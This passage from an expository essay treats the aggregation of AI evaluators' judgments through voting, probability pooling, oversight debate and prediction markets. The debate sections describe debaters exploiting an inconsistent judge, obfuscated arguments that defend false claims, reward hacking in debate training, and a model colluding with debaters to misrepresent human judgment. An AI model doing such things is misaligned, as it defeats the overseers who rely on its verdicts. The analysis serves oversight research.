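The Borda count avoids cycles by giving each draft points for its place in each ranking, but the choice between two drafts can then depend on a third. Suppose three evaluators rank the drafts X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X, with two points for first place and one for second. Y wins with seven points to X's six. If Z drops out, X beats Y by three votes to two, even though every evaluator ranked Z below Y. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy five conditions that each look reasonable. One of them is that the ranking of two options shouldn't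 depend on a third.

In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merge the pairwise preferences of several AI evaluators into one graph and then remove its cycles. In the example of the three drafts, removing the cycle means overruling at least one two-thirds majority.

### Means, medians and log-odds

If every member of an ensemble gives coherent probabilities and answers every question, the mean of their forecasts is also coherent. For example, when exactly one of several outcomes will happen, each member's probabilities add up to 1, so the averages also add up to 1.

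Taking the median of each probability can turn coherent forecasts into an incoherent one, though designers may prefer the median because one extreme answer can't move it far. Suppose three members forecast a race between three candidates, and each gives 80% to a different candidate and 10% to each of the others. Each candidate gets one 80% and two 10%s, so all three medians are 10%, and they add up to 30% instead of 100%. If the ensemble sold tickets at these prices, each paying a dollar if its candidate won, a trader could buy all three for 30 cents and collect a dollar whoever won.

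Another popular method is to average log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than the mean on real data, perhaps because it gives more weight to low probabilities. Suppose one member gives three candidates 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. The odds for the first candidate are 4 to 1 and 1 to 9. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of √(4 × 1/9), or 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40%. The second candidate also gets 40% and the third stays at 10%, so the total is 90%.

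On a single yes-or-no question, both methods give probabilities of "yes" and "no" that add up to 1. With more than two possible outcomes, both must turn some sets of coherent forecasts into an incoherent result. This follows from a theorem by Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981), which Dietrich and List (2014) present in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. Under the theorem, only a weighted mean combines the forecasts for each event separately, preserves a forecast that all members share, and always turns coherent forecasts into a coherent result.

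The weights must be the same for every event, so the panel cannot rely on a different expert for each question. For example, one member might give three candidates 60%, 20% and 20%, while another gives them 20%, 60% and 20%. If the first member knows the first candidate best and the second member knows the second best, and the designer relies entirely on the better-informed member for each, those two candidates get 60% each. The third gets 20% from either member, so the total is 140%.

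Averaging can also produce incoherent judgments when members answer different questions. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with three forecasters in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. Alice gives p 75% and q 20%. Bob gives p 60% and "p and q" 40%. Chris gives q and "p and q" 0% each. Each forecaster is coherent, but the averages are 10% for q and 20% for "p and q", which is incoherent because "p and q" can't be more likely than q. This could easily happen to a panel of AI evaluators that splits up the questions to save computing time.

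Averaging can create a different inconsistency when new evidence arrives. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) lists this among the objections to the mean. Suppose evaluator A thinks event E has an 80% chance and that, if E happens, H has a 90% chance. Evaluator B puts these figures at 20% and 10%. Their mean probability is 50% for E and 37% for E and H together, which implies a 74% chance of H if E happens. But if E happens and both evaluators update, their mean for H is only 50%. A trader could sell the panel a ticket that pays $1 if H happens for 74 cents, refundable if E doesn't happen, and buy it back for 50 cents if E does.

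Changing the weights prevents this. A gave E four times the probability that B did, so after E happens A should have four times B's weight, which brings the mean for H back to 74%. This adjustment rewards an evaluator for predicting something that happened, unlike weighting by agreement with the consensus.

Geometric pooling, which multiplies the members' probabilities, takes a root and divides by the total, doesn't need the adjustment. But each outcome's pooled probability also depends on the probabilities the members give the other outcomes, which can produce odd results. In the example where two members both give the third candidate 10%, that candidate ends up with 15%.

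### Averaging members that are already incoherent

The mean of incoherent forecasts is usually incoherent too, but never more so than the members are on average. Andrews and Sarkar derive this from the convexity of their measure, the largest sure profit per dollar staked. A trader could find the bets that earn the most against the mean forecast and place them against each member separately. Because the mean price is the average of the members' prices, the sure profits and losses would average out to the profit against the mean. The trader can do at least as well by choosing the best bets for each member, so the members' average incoherence is at least as high as the mean's.

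How far the mean's incoherence falls below the members' average incoherence depends on whether the members err in different directions. If one evaluator gives each party in a two-party race a 60% chance of winning and another gives each 40%, the mean is 50% for each, which is coherent. The errors of Pettigrew's two hypothetical flu experts don't cancel. Amira gives a pandemic in a certain year 50% and no pandemic 10%, while Benito gives these 20% and 60%, so both experts' totals are below 100%. A trader can guarantee a profit of 20 cents per dollar of stake against Amira, 10 cents against Benito and 15 cents against their mean, which is no lower than the average of the two experts' figures.

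Averaging generally reduces random scatter but not a shared bias. Suppose evaluators' probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 110% on average, with a typical scatter of 12 percentage points around that figure. Averaging nine independent evaluators cuts the scatter to 4 points, but the total is still about 110%. Asking one model repeatedly may produce little scatter to reduce, which is why Andrews and Sarkar gained little by averaging five nearly identical sets of answers.

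### How many evaluators a panel is worth

Scatter also cancels more slowly when evaluators make the same mistakes. Let each of N evaluators have errors of variance v, and let r be the error correlation between any two of them. The error of their mean then has variance

v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N

The mean of n independent evaluators would have an error variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

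n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten evaluators with an error correlation (r) of 0.7 count as 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent evaluators. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

| Error correlation (r) | 3 evaluators | 10 evaluators | 100 evaluators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
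| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula assumes that all evaluators are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. This simplification seems tolerable. With it, Kohli found an effective number of 2.18 for nine AI judges, and a method that uses the whole pattern of correlations gave 2.16.

Correlation between judges also makes a unanimous verdict weaker evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with a correlation of about 0.2 provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Treating their votes as independent would underestimate the variance of the mean vote by a factor of 2.85.

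When evaluators' errors are correlated, Condorcet's jury theorem no longer guarantees that the majority of a large panel is almost certainly right. Even when errors are independent, majority voting lowers accuracy on any type of question where the evaluators are worse than chance. Nine independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 27% of the time.

### What repairs cost

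A designer can let the combining rule produce incoherent probabilities and repair them afterwards. Renormalising divides each probability by the total. Projecting replaces them with the nearest coherent probabilities, usually by squared distance. For an event and its opposite, this normally means adding the same amount to both. Renormalising turns Amira's 50% and 10% into 83% and 17%, while projecting turns them into 70% and 30%.

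The order of the steps can matter too. If the designer renormalises Amira's and Benito's forecasts and then takes their mean, the pandemic gets 54%. Taking the mean first gives 50%. Pettigrew shows that the order makes no difference to the mean if the designer uses projection by squared distance instead of renormalising. In this example, the pandemic then gets 50% either way.

As Pettigrew explains, projecting an incoherent forecast onto the nearest coherent one improves its score whatever happens. Projection lowers Amira's squared error from 0.26 to 0.18 if the pandemic comes and from 1.06 to 0.98 if it doesn't. Renormalising has a similar guarantee under a logarithmic score but not under squared error. It would raise Amira's squared error from 1.06 to 1.39 if no pandemic came.

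But forecasts can still be poor after a guaranteed improvement. Predd and colleagues tested an approximate form of projection on 47 business students who had forecast events involving ten stocks. The students' average squared error per question was 0.309. Simple averaging reduced it to 0.286. Projecting the whole panel's forecasts together reduced it to 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

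These repairs, like a Dutch book, require knowing how the questions are logically related. If somebody wrongly records that rain on Saturday and rain on Sunday exclude each other, projection will lower two forecasts that may have been right. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, suggest combining the forecasts for basic events first and letting the results constrain the others. If the combined forecast for q is 10%, for instance, the forecast for "p and q" can be at most 10%. This method also requires knowing which events are basic.

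Exact projection can take too long even when every link is recorded. Predd and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They enforce coherence within small groups, such as two events and their conjunction, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Their program processed the students' 1,598 forecasts in about ten seconds, whereas an earlier method took hours.

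The drawback is that contradictions between groups can remain. Suppose a panel gives A, B and C a 50% probability each and gives 0% to any two of them happening together. Each group of two events and their conjunction is coherent. But if no two of the events can happen together, their probabilities can add up to at most 100%, and here they add up to 150%.

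## What debate theory says about an inconsistent judge

Unlike an ensemble, an oversight debate rewards agents for exposing each other's errors. But the judge decides who wins, and the judge's verdicts can contradict one another. Debate theory offers much more protection against dishonest debaters than against an inconsistent judge.

### From a hard question to an easy one

An oversight debate is a zero-sum game, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. The researchers hope that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will tell the truth in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy.

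A debate can settle a question far too large for the judge because it follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are only eight. Asked for the count in each half, she has to lie about at least one, and says five up to 10 and four above 10. Bob disputes the five. Alice splits it into three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob disputes the two. After another split or two, Alice has to claim that 9 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 9 is prime. Each step halves the range, so about twenty steps are enough for a million numbers.

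This repeated splitting is called recursive debate. Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks proposed solutions can answer only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

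However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable judge exists for each problem, not that debate works with whatever judge is available. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude from the theorem that people could supervise models that solve such problems, and argues that research on oversight should focus on learning instead. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, extends the theory to a judge whose answers are partly random. Randomness is a milder defect than inconsistency, because averaging many rulings removes it.

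### Winning a round doesn't change the judge

A debater who wins by exploiting a judge's inconsistency can use the same trick in the next debate, because winning does not change the judge. In a market, by contrast, exploiting an inconsistent price moves the price, so the profit shrinks with every trade. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes debate as a game between two AI agents "with the human as passive judge". Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game, and in their experiment they worked out the debaters' best play against a fixed judge.

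Suppose three answers to a question are possible and X is correct. After hearing the best arguments on each side, the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each 80% of the time. Both debaters choose their answers at the same moment. A debater's chance of winning depends on its own answer and its opponent's:

| Own answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 80% | 20% |
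| Y | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Z | 80% | 20% | 50% |

If one debater always says X, the other can say Z and win 80% of the time. Z then loses to Y, and Y loses to X. The only equilibrium is for both debaters to give each answer a third of the time, so each debater has a 50% chance of winning. More training can't settle the question, because the debaters are already playing as well as this judge allows. They give the correct answer no more often than random guessing would.

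Irving and colleagues worry about a different cycle, in which debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies, and then lose to an opponent that starts lying again. Better training might prevent that cycle. They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, to see whether it settles before the debate ends. The judge in the example could pass this test, because its opinion can settle within every debate. Having the debaters answer in turn would give a better warning sign, because the second to answer could always choose the answer that beats the first, and would win 80% of its debates.

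Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. If nine judges with these preferences vote independently, the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X about 98% of the time, and the equilibrium still gives each option a third. A panel can even create a cycle from consistent rankings, as the three evaluators of X, Y and Z did.

Partial improvements to the judge can make the debaters give the best answer, X, less often. In a cycle like this, the debaters give each answer in proportion to how far the judge's preference between the other two exceeds 50%. If the judge comes to prefer X to Y 95% of the time instead of 80%, the share of X falls from 33% to 29% and the share of Z rises to 43%. Reducing the judge's mistaken preference for Z over X works better, but slowly at first. Lowering it from 80% to 55% raises the share of X only to 46%. Once the judge prefers Z to X less than 50% of the time, X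 beats both rivals and the debaters always say X.

An inconsistent judge is therefore harmless as long as the correct answer beats every other answer more than half the time. The judge's preferences among wrong answers can be circular without affecting the result. In *Writeup*, a report on debates they organised at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that verdicts between two liars hardly matter because they don't change the best strategy. They tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is honest.

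A consistent judge can still lead debate to the wrong answer. Suppose Z is wrong, but the judge ranks it first, X second and Y third. These preferences contain no cycle, so debate settles on an answer, but the debaters will always say Z because the judge ranks it first.

### Showing the judge the conflict

Debaters could make the judge's contradictions part of the debate. Cross-examination, the best-developed tool of this kind, deals with contradictions in the debaters' own arguments. In one physics problem that Barnes and colleagues used, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. A dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater can switch between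 the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacks.

Cross-examination prevents this by putting questions to a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent will attack. If it commits to one meaning, the opponent attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If different copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

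Appeals to earlier rulings could do the same for the judge's contradictions. In the example, a debater defending X against Z could point out that the judge has preferred X to Y and Y to Z, and should therefore prefer X to Z. A debater who is about to lose has an incentive to make this appeal. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge sees earlier rounds of the same debate, but this appeal would also need a record of rulings from other debates.

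The appeal proves that at least one of the three rulings is wrong, but not which one. X wins if the judge drops the preference for Z over X, Z wins if the judge drops Y over Z, and Y wins if the judge drops X over Y. A judge who chose between these repairs at random would reach the correct answer a third of the time, as often as before the repair, and would then stick to whichever answer resulted. To do better than this, the judge has to hear good arguments about which ruling to drop.

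The judge must also carry the revision into later debates. A person may remember it, but an AI judge with fixed weights will repeat its old rulings unless someone retrains it or shows it the record every time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that human and AI judges differ even within single debates. The debaters also have no lasting interest in repairing the judge. Two equally strong debaters each win half their debates whether or not the judge is consistent, so they repair it only as a by-product of trying to win a particular round. If debaters can repair a judge, they can also distort it, which is the danger that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* raises.

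### Flaws that both debaters know about but can't find

Even with a reliable judge, an honest debater may be unable to prove that an argument is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments that both debaters know to be flawed although neither can find the flaw, and calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simple example is RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of two primes but never publicly factored. An honest debater can show with a standard test that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime by picking some number N and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below N and none above N. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to learn something about the factors, and doing that reliably would amount to factoring the number. Splitting the ranges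 further only spreads the error over more claims.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two steps is false. If A is true, it's the implication, and otherwise it's the first step. The debater then defends each step in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, of which one is false, and a judge who checks one step at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

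The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because a dishonest debater can attack a long honest argument by insisting that it must contain an error somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater trusts it, the other doubts it, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano doubt that RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate, since the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They found no such clue in their physics debates. In the honest arguments they examined, the debaters' probabilities for the final steps differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

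The obstacle here is that the flaw can be hard to find. An honest debater who knows that a conclusion is wrong must still find the faulty step to win, whereas the arbitrageurs in the finance models can bet against a price simply because they know it is wrong. A trader who knew that RSA-2048 was not prime could sell a ticket that pays if it is, without knowing any of its factors, provided that somebody eventually settled the bet. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws.

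### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the doubting debater express doubt as probabilities. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks the argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward, which is larger on average when the estimator thinks the prover's answer more likely.
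2. The prover declares whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The rules compare the estimator's earlier probability for the claim with the one that the new probabilities imply. On average, the prover wins the difference if it predicted the direction correctly, and pays it if it predicted the wrong direction.
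5. The prover picks one subclaim to contest, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round the judge rules on the contested subclaim, and the prover wins or pays the gap between the ruling and the estimator's probability.

The prover loses whenever the estimator gains. In earlier versions of recursive debate, the doubter had to choose which subclaim to attack. In this version, the prover has to show where the estimator is wrong, so the prover no longer benefits from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

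Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. If the prover picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, it gains 10 cents per dollar at stake when the subclaim is true and loses 90 cents when it is false. The subclaim is true nine times out of ten, so the prover gains nothing on average.

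### What the stability condition demands

An estimator can also assign an unreasonably low probability to a sound argument. To protect an honest prover, the protocol needs arguments that aren't too sensitive to errors in any one part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors coincide.

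They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Overturning that majority requires reversing a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Choosing that quarter at random gives each favourable study a 25% chance of reversal but overturns the majority every time. The error is 25% for each favourable study and 100% for the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If only 51% of the studies were favourable, ρ would be 51.

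A proof is far less stable, because it fails if any step fails. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all true. The estimator can give each step a 99.6% chance of being true and assume that at most one step is false. It then gives the conclusion only a 60% chance of being true. An honest prover has almost nothing to contest, because the probability for each step is off by only 0.4 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping prover-estimator debate for less exact evidence.

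The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in this condition. An earlier preprint limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability (its probability given the answers to others), but the main theorem didn't follow from that limit. The new definition limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability, as in the drug example.

### How an inconsistent estimator loses

An estimator is penalized if its probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next and the prover predicts the direction of the inconsistency. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so an estimator can't gain from an early lie that it later abandons.

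For example, suppose ρ is 4 and the debate has one split before the judge rules. The opening answer is worth 1/16, the comparison between rounds 1/4, and the judge's ruling 1. The claim is true, and the prover answers that it is. An estimator that answers 100% gives the prover 0.0625 on average. If it answers 60% instead, it gives the prover 0.0375, which is 0.025 less. The prover then declares the 60% too low.

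If the estimator gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they imply 100% for the claim. The gap is 40 points, and the prover earns a quarter of it, or 0.1. The estimator can close the gap by giving probabilities that again imply 60%, but then, by stability, at least one subclaim must be off by ten points or more. The prover contests that subclaim, the judge rules on it, and the prover earns at least 0.1, so the estimator loses at least 0.1 to avoid losing 0.025.

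This resembles a Dutch book, but a trader sees both prices before betting against them, whereas the prover has to predict the direction of the inconsistency before seeing the new probabilities. The prover can't exploit the probabilities within a single set of subclaims, because the estimator divides 100% among all the combinations and so can't break the probability rules. Contradictions can survive across the rest of the argument, because the debate follows only one subclaim at each split. But training adjusts the estimator after its losses, whereas losing verdicts never change the judge.

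### What the theorem promises

Completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover can win. If the prover knows the answer to every subclaim in its argument and the argument is ρ-stable, it can earn an average reward of at least (1/ρ)^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. This holds against any estimator, regardless of its computing power. With ρ = 4 and one split, the bound is the 1/16 in the example.

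Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can gain. For every prover there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that keeps the prover's average reward to at most the honest reward times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. A prover that is right 60% of the time can earn only about 60% of what an honest one could. Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If the only available argument is unstable, the prover loses even when it is right, so the protocol gives up some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones.

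These guarantees have limits. The computation the estimator needs grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim per split, so each split must have few subclaims. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct one, because every step requires the correct answers. Whether training would find such an estimator remains open. The theory also assumes that the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then adapts to it, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

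Li and colleagues point out that soundness holds only on average over many questions, and only for a weaker kind of equilibrium than in earlier protocols. They propose a new protocol with worst-case guarantees.

The protocol assumes throughout that the judge answers small questions correctly. At the last stage, it checks the prover's consistency by asking for the relevant evidence without telling the prover how the debate got there, but it has no similar check on the judge.

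### What the debate safety case assumes about the judge

A safety case is a developer's reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, where a few mistakes would do little damage. The paper compares debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every branch. Debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers with a fraction of the work. Those answers are only as good as the judge's rulings, so the safety case needs several assumptions about the judge.

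People's rulings must have limited systematic error. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, but worry about errors that always point the same way, such as those caused by bias or emotion. The circular preferences in the example are errors of this second kind. Averaging over many debates removes the 20% of rulings that go the other way but leaves the cycle intact.

Buhl and colleagues propose measuring systematic error in trial debates on questions with known answers, but they don't know how low it has to be, or whether results from mathematics would carry over to questions that nobody can check. A low error rate may not be enough. The judge in the example misjudges the correct answer against only one of its two rivals, yet the debaters give the correct answer only a third of the time. Debaters also have an incentive to look for such errors. *Debate Training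 Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes exploiting the judge as the default outcome of debate training with current methods, unless the designer restricts the debaters.

Human time is expensive, so an AI model trained to imitate human judges would decide most debates. Its systematic error relative to those judges must be limited. Buhl and colleagues worry most that a capable model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. But an honest and accurate model can still be inconsistent, because it would reproduce any circular preferences the human judges have.

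The judge's rulings on separate subclaims also have to fit together. Suppose a research agent argues that a new training method makes models reliable, and that reliable models need no further checks. In the evidence for the first subclaim, "reliable" means passing a set of tests, but the second subclaim is true only if it means never failing. A judge who sees one subclaim at a time can accept both without noticing that the conclusion doesn't follow. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate doesn't catch this and that cross-examination does, and they hope a future protocol will combine the two.

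They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they don't consider the whole argument strong with current techniques. Their suggestions include better tools for judges and a rule that lets debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Such a rule might keep some bad rulings out of a debate, but it wouldn't compare the judge's rulings with one another.

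## What a market of evaluators guarantees in theory

When two prices in a market contradict each other, a single agent can profit by trading on the contradiction, and the trade can remove it by moving the prices. Markets of evaluators have stronger theoretical guarantees than panels or debates, but these guarantees depend on how the questions are linked, what the traders know, how long they can trade, and whether anyone ever learns the answers.

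### How an automated market maker sets prices

The usual pricing formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2003. An automated market maker sells tickets that pay $1 if the answer to a question is yes, and others that pay $1 if it is no. When traders hold Y yes-tickets and N no-tickets, Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, give the market maker's cost function as

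C = b · ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Traders pay the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of one more yes-ticket is

p = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The yes-price and the no-price always add up to $1, so the market maker can't contradict itself on a single question.

Suppose b is 100, a "yes" ticket costs 50 cents, and an evaluator gives "yes" an 80% chance. Each ticket it buys raises the price. It should stop buying at 80 cents, because the next ticket would cost more than its expected payoff. By then it has bought about 139 tickets for $91.63. If the answer is yes, it makes $47.00, and if the answer is no, it loses the $91.63. By its own probabilities, its expected profit is about $19. In general, a trader who moves the price of the eventual outcome from p to p′ earns b · ln(p′/p), which is a loss if the price fell.

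The market maker pays for the traders' profits, but with n possible outcomes and equal starting prices it can never lose more than b · ln n, which is $69.31 here. A larger b raises this limit and also means that it takes more money to move the price. An evaluator with only $50 could raise the price from 50 cents to about 70. If b were 1,000, the same $50 would raise it to about 52 cents, and the market maker could lose up to $693.

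### Separate markets and one large market

Linked questions cause problems when each has its own market. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues point out that bets on a horse to win at a racetrack don't directly change the odds on the same horse finishing in the top two, because the track handles the two kinds of bet separately.

*Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) uses the 2010 American college basketball tournament, a 64-team, six-round knockout. Duke and Cornell could meet in the fifth round, so at most one could win five or more games. Suppose each team has its own market with b = 100, and each market gives its team a 60% chance of winning at least five games. Each market is coherent on its own, but the two prices add up to 120%.

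A trader can bet against both teams until each price falls to 50%. The bets cost about $36.50 and pay at least $40.50, because at least one bet must win, so the trader makes a sure profit of about $4. Kroer and colleagues prove that the largest sure profit equals a measure of the distance between the quoted prices and the nearest coherent ones, and that taking this profit moves the prices to those coherent ones. The trader earns money for the kind of repair that a panel's designer makes by projection. But if Duke's true chance was 60% and Cornell's was 20%, the repair made Duke's price less accurate.

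The $4 is also the most that anyone would spend to find this contradiction. More generally, Cotton (2026) states in *Non-Convex Market Makers* that a contradiction persists when every available way of finding it costs at least as much as exploiting it would earn after fees. A trader with cheaper computing can therefore have a sure profit in a market where ordinary traders have none.

A single combinatorial market on the whole tournament can't produce such a contradiction. The market maker prices every possible set of results, and the price of a bet on Duke is the sum of the prices of all the sets in which that bet wins. Every bet's price comes from the same probabilities, so no combination of bets guarantees a profit. The maximum subsidy is also the same as for 63 separate yes-or-no markets. Although the 63 games have 2^63 possible sets of results, about nine quintillion, the market maker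 can lose at most $4,367 with b = 100.

Computing the prices is much harder. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues prove that computing them is #P-hard even when traders can bet only that a certain horse finishes in a certain position, or only that one horse beats another. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. In a race with 20 horses, the formula for a single price has a term for each of the 2.4 quintillion possible finishing orders.

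Methods can work well in practice even when the problem is hard in the worst case. Kroer and colleagues start from simple separate markets and have the market maker do the arbitrage. Between trades, it runs integer-programming software to look for sure profits and adjusts the prices to remove them. They want traders to earn money by supplying information, not computation. They tested the method on 88,000 trades in about 5,000 kinds of bet on the 2010 tournament. Once the calculations ran fast enough, its prices were more accurate than those of an earlier method that removed only some of the contradictions. *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (2024) describes another approach that arranges linked markets in levels from coarse to fine and keeps prices coherent across all levels after every trade.

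A market maker can see exactly how bets on a tournament are linked by looking at the bracket, but for most questions put to AI evaluators, someone would first have to write down the links.

### When the price leaves out what traders know

Even in a coherent market, the price can fail to reflect information that the traders have between them. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) describes a market on whether a candidate will win the US presidency. One trader, a political analyst, knows whether the candidate's election result will match their result in the Iowa caucus, but doesn't know what happened in Iowa. The other, a caucus-goer, knows whether the candidate won Iowa, but not what that means for the election. The four combinations of Iowa result and match or mismatch are equally likely beforehand.

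Two traders can together have enough information to know who will be president, even though each alone puts a candidate's chances at 50% whatever their private information is. Neither then has a reason to move the price from 50 cents, and neither can learn from the other. Both are rational, their probabilities are coherent and they agree, but the price is no more informative than a coin toss. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or. It could also arise when AI evaluators divide up a calculation. If one evaluator knows whether the first half contains a sign error and another knows the same about the second half, the answer is right when neither half has an error or when both do, because two sign errors cancel. If each half has an even chance of an error, both evaluators give the answer a 50% chance of being right.

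*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) shows which securities avoid this problem. In one of its models, traders with the same prior beliefs take turns revising a public prediction under a market scoring rule. Each trader has some private information, and together their information determines the security's value. A security is separable if, while its value is in doubt, no single price matches what every trader would expect under each possible piece of private information. Traders in a separable security therefore can't get stuck as the analyst and the caucus-goer did.

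Ostrovsky proves that the price of a separable security converges to its true value in every equilibrium, even if traders hide what they know for a while to profit later. If a security isn't separable, then for some prior beliefs the price stays wrong in at least one equilibrium.

The argument that separability is enough uses a hypothetical outsider who has no private information and learns only from the predictions. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the value was still in doubt, separability implies that some trader could expect a profit from revising the prediction, and that this profit wouldn't shrink toward zero as trading continued. A profit-maximising trader would eventually make that revision, so the beliefs can settle only when the value is known.

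Securities that pay in exactly one possible state of the world are separable, and so are those whose value is a sum of the traders' signals. The two evaluators would therefore succeed if they traded a security whose value was the number of sign errors in the calculation. In the election example, Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan add a market on the Iowa result. The caucus-goer trades there, and the analyst sees the price move and then trades on the election. But guaranteeing success whatever the traders know can require a prohibitive number of extra markets, and finding the smallest sufficient set in a given list is NP-hard.

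A small change in the odds could also break the deadlock. If the candidate's chance of winning Iowa had been 51%, the analyst would expect 51 cents if the two results match and 49 cents if they don't. Trading on that belief would reveal to the caucus-goer whether they match, provided the caucus-goer noticed the one-cent move and knew why it happened. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) finds that small changes in private information can also make a separable security non-separable. But it finds that nearly all securities aggregate information if traders can buy further signals cheaply enough. That is encouraging for AI evaluators, which can often run another check for a few cents.

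Evidence that others can verify also helps. According to *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025), suitably verifiable information leads to the true value for every security, separable or not. An evaluator that can point to the line with the sign error doesn't need to convey it through the price. Without such evidence, traders have to infer what others know from how they trade. In trials reported in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), AI traders did this less well as the problems became harder.

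### Coherence in the limit, without a deadline

Some contradictions are hard to find because the link between the questions is difficult mathematics. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this difficulty, because it requires a coherent reasoner to be certain of every logical truth from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one that a computer can meet.

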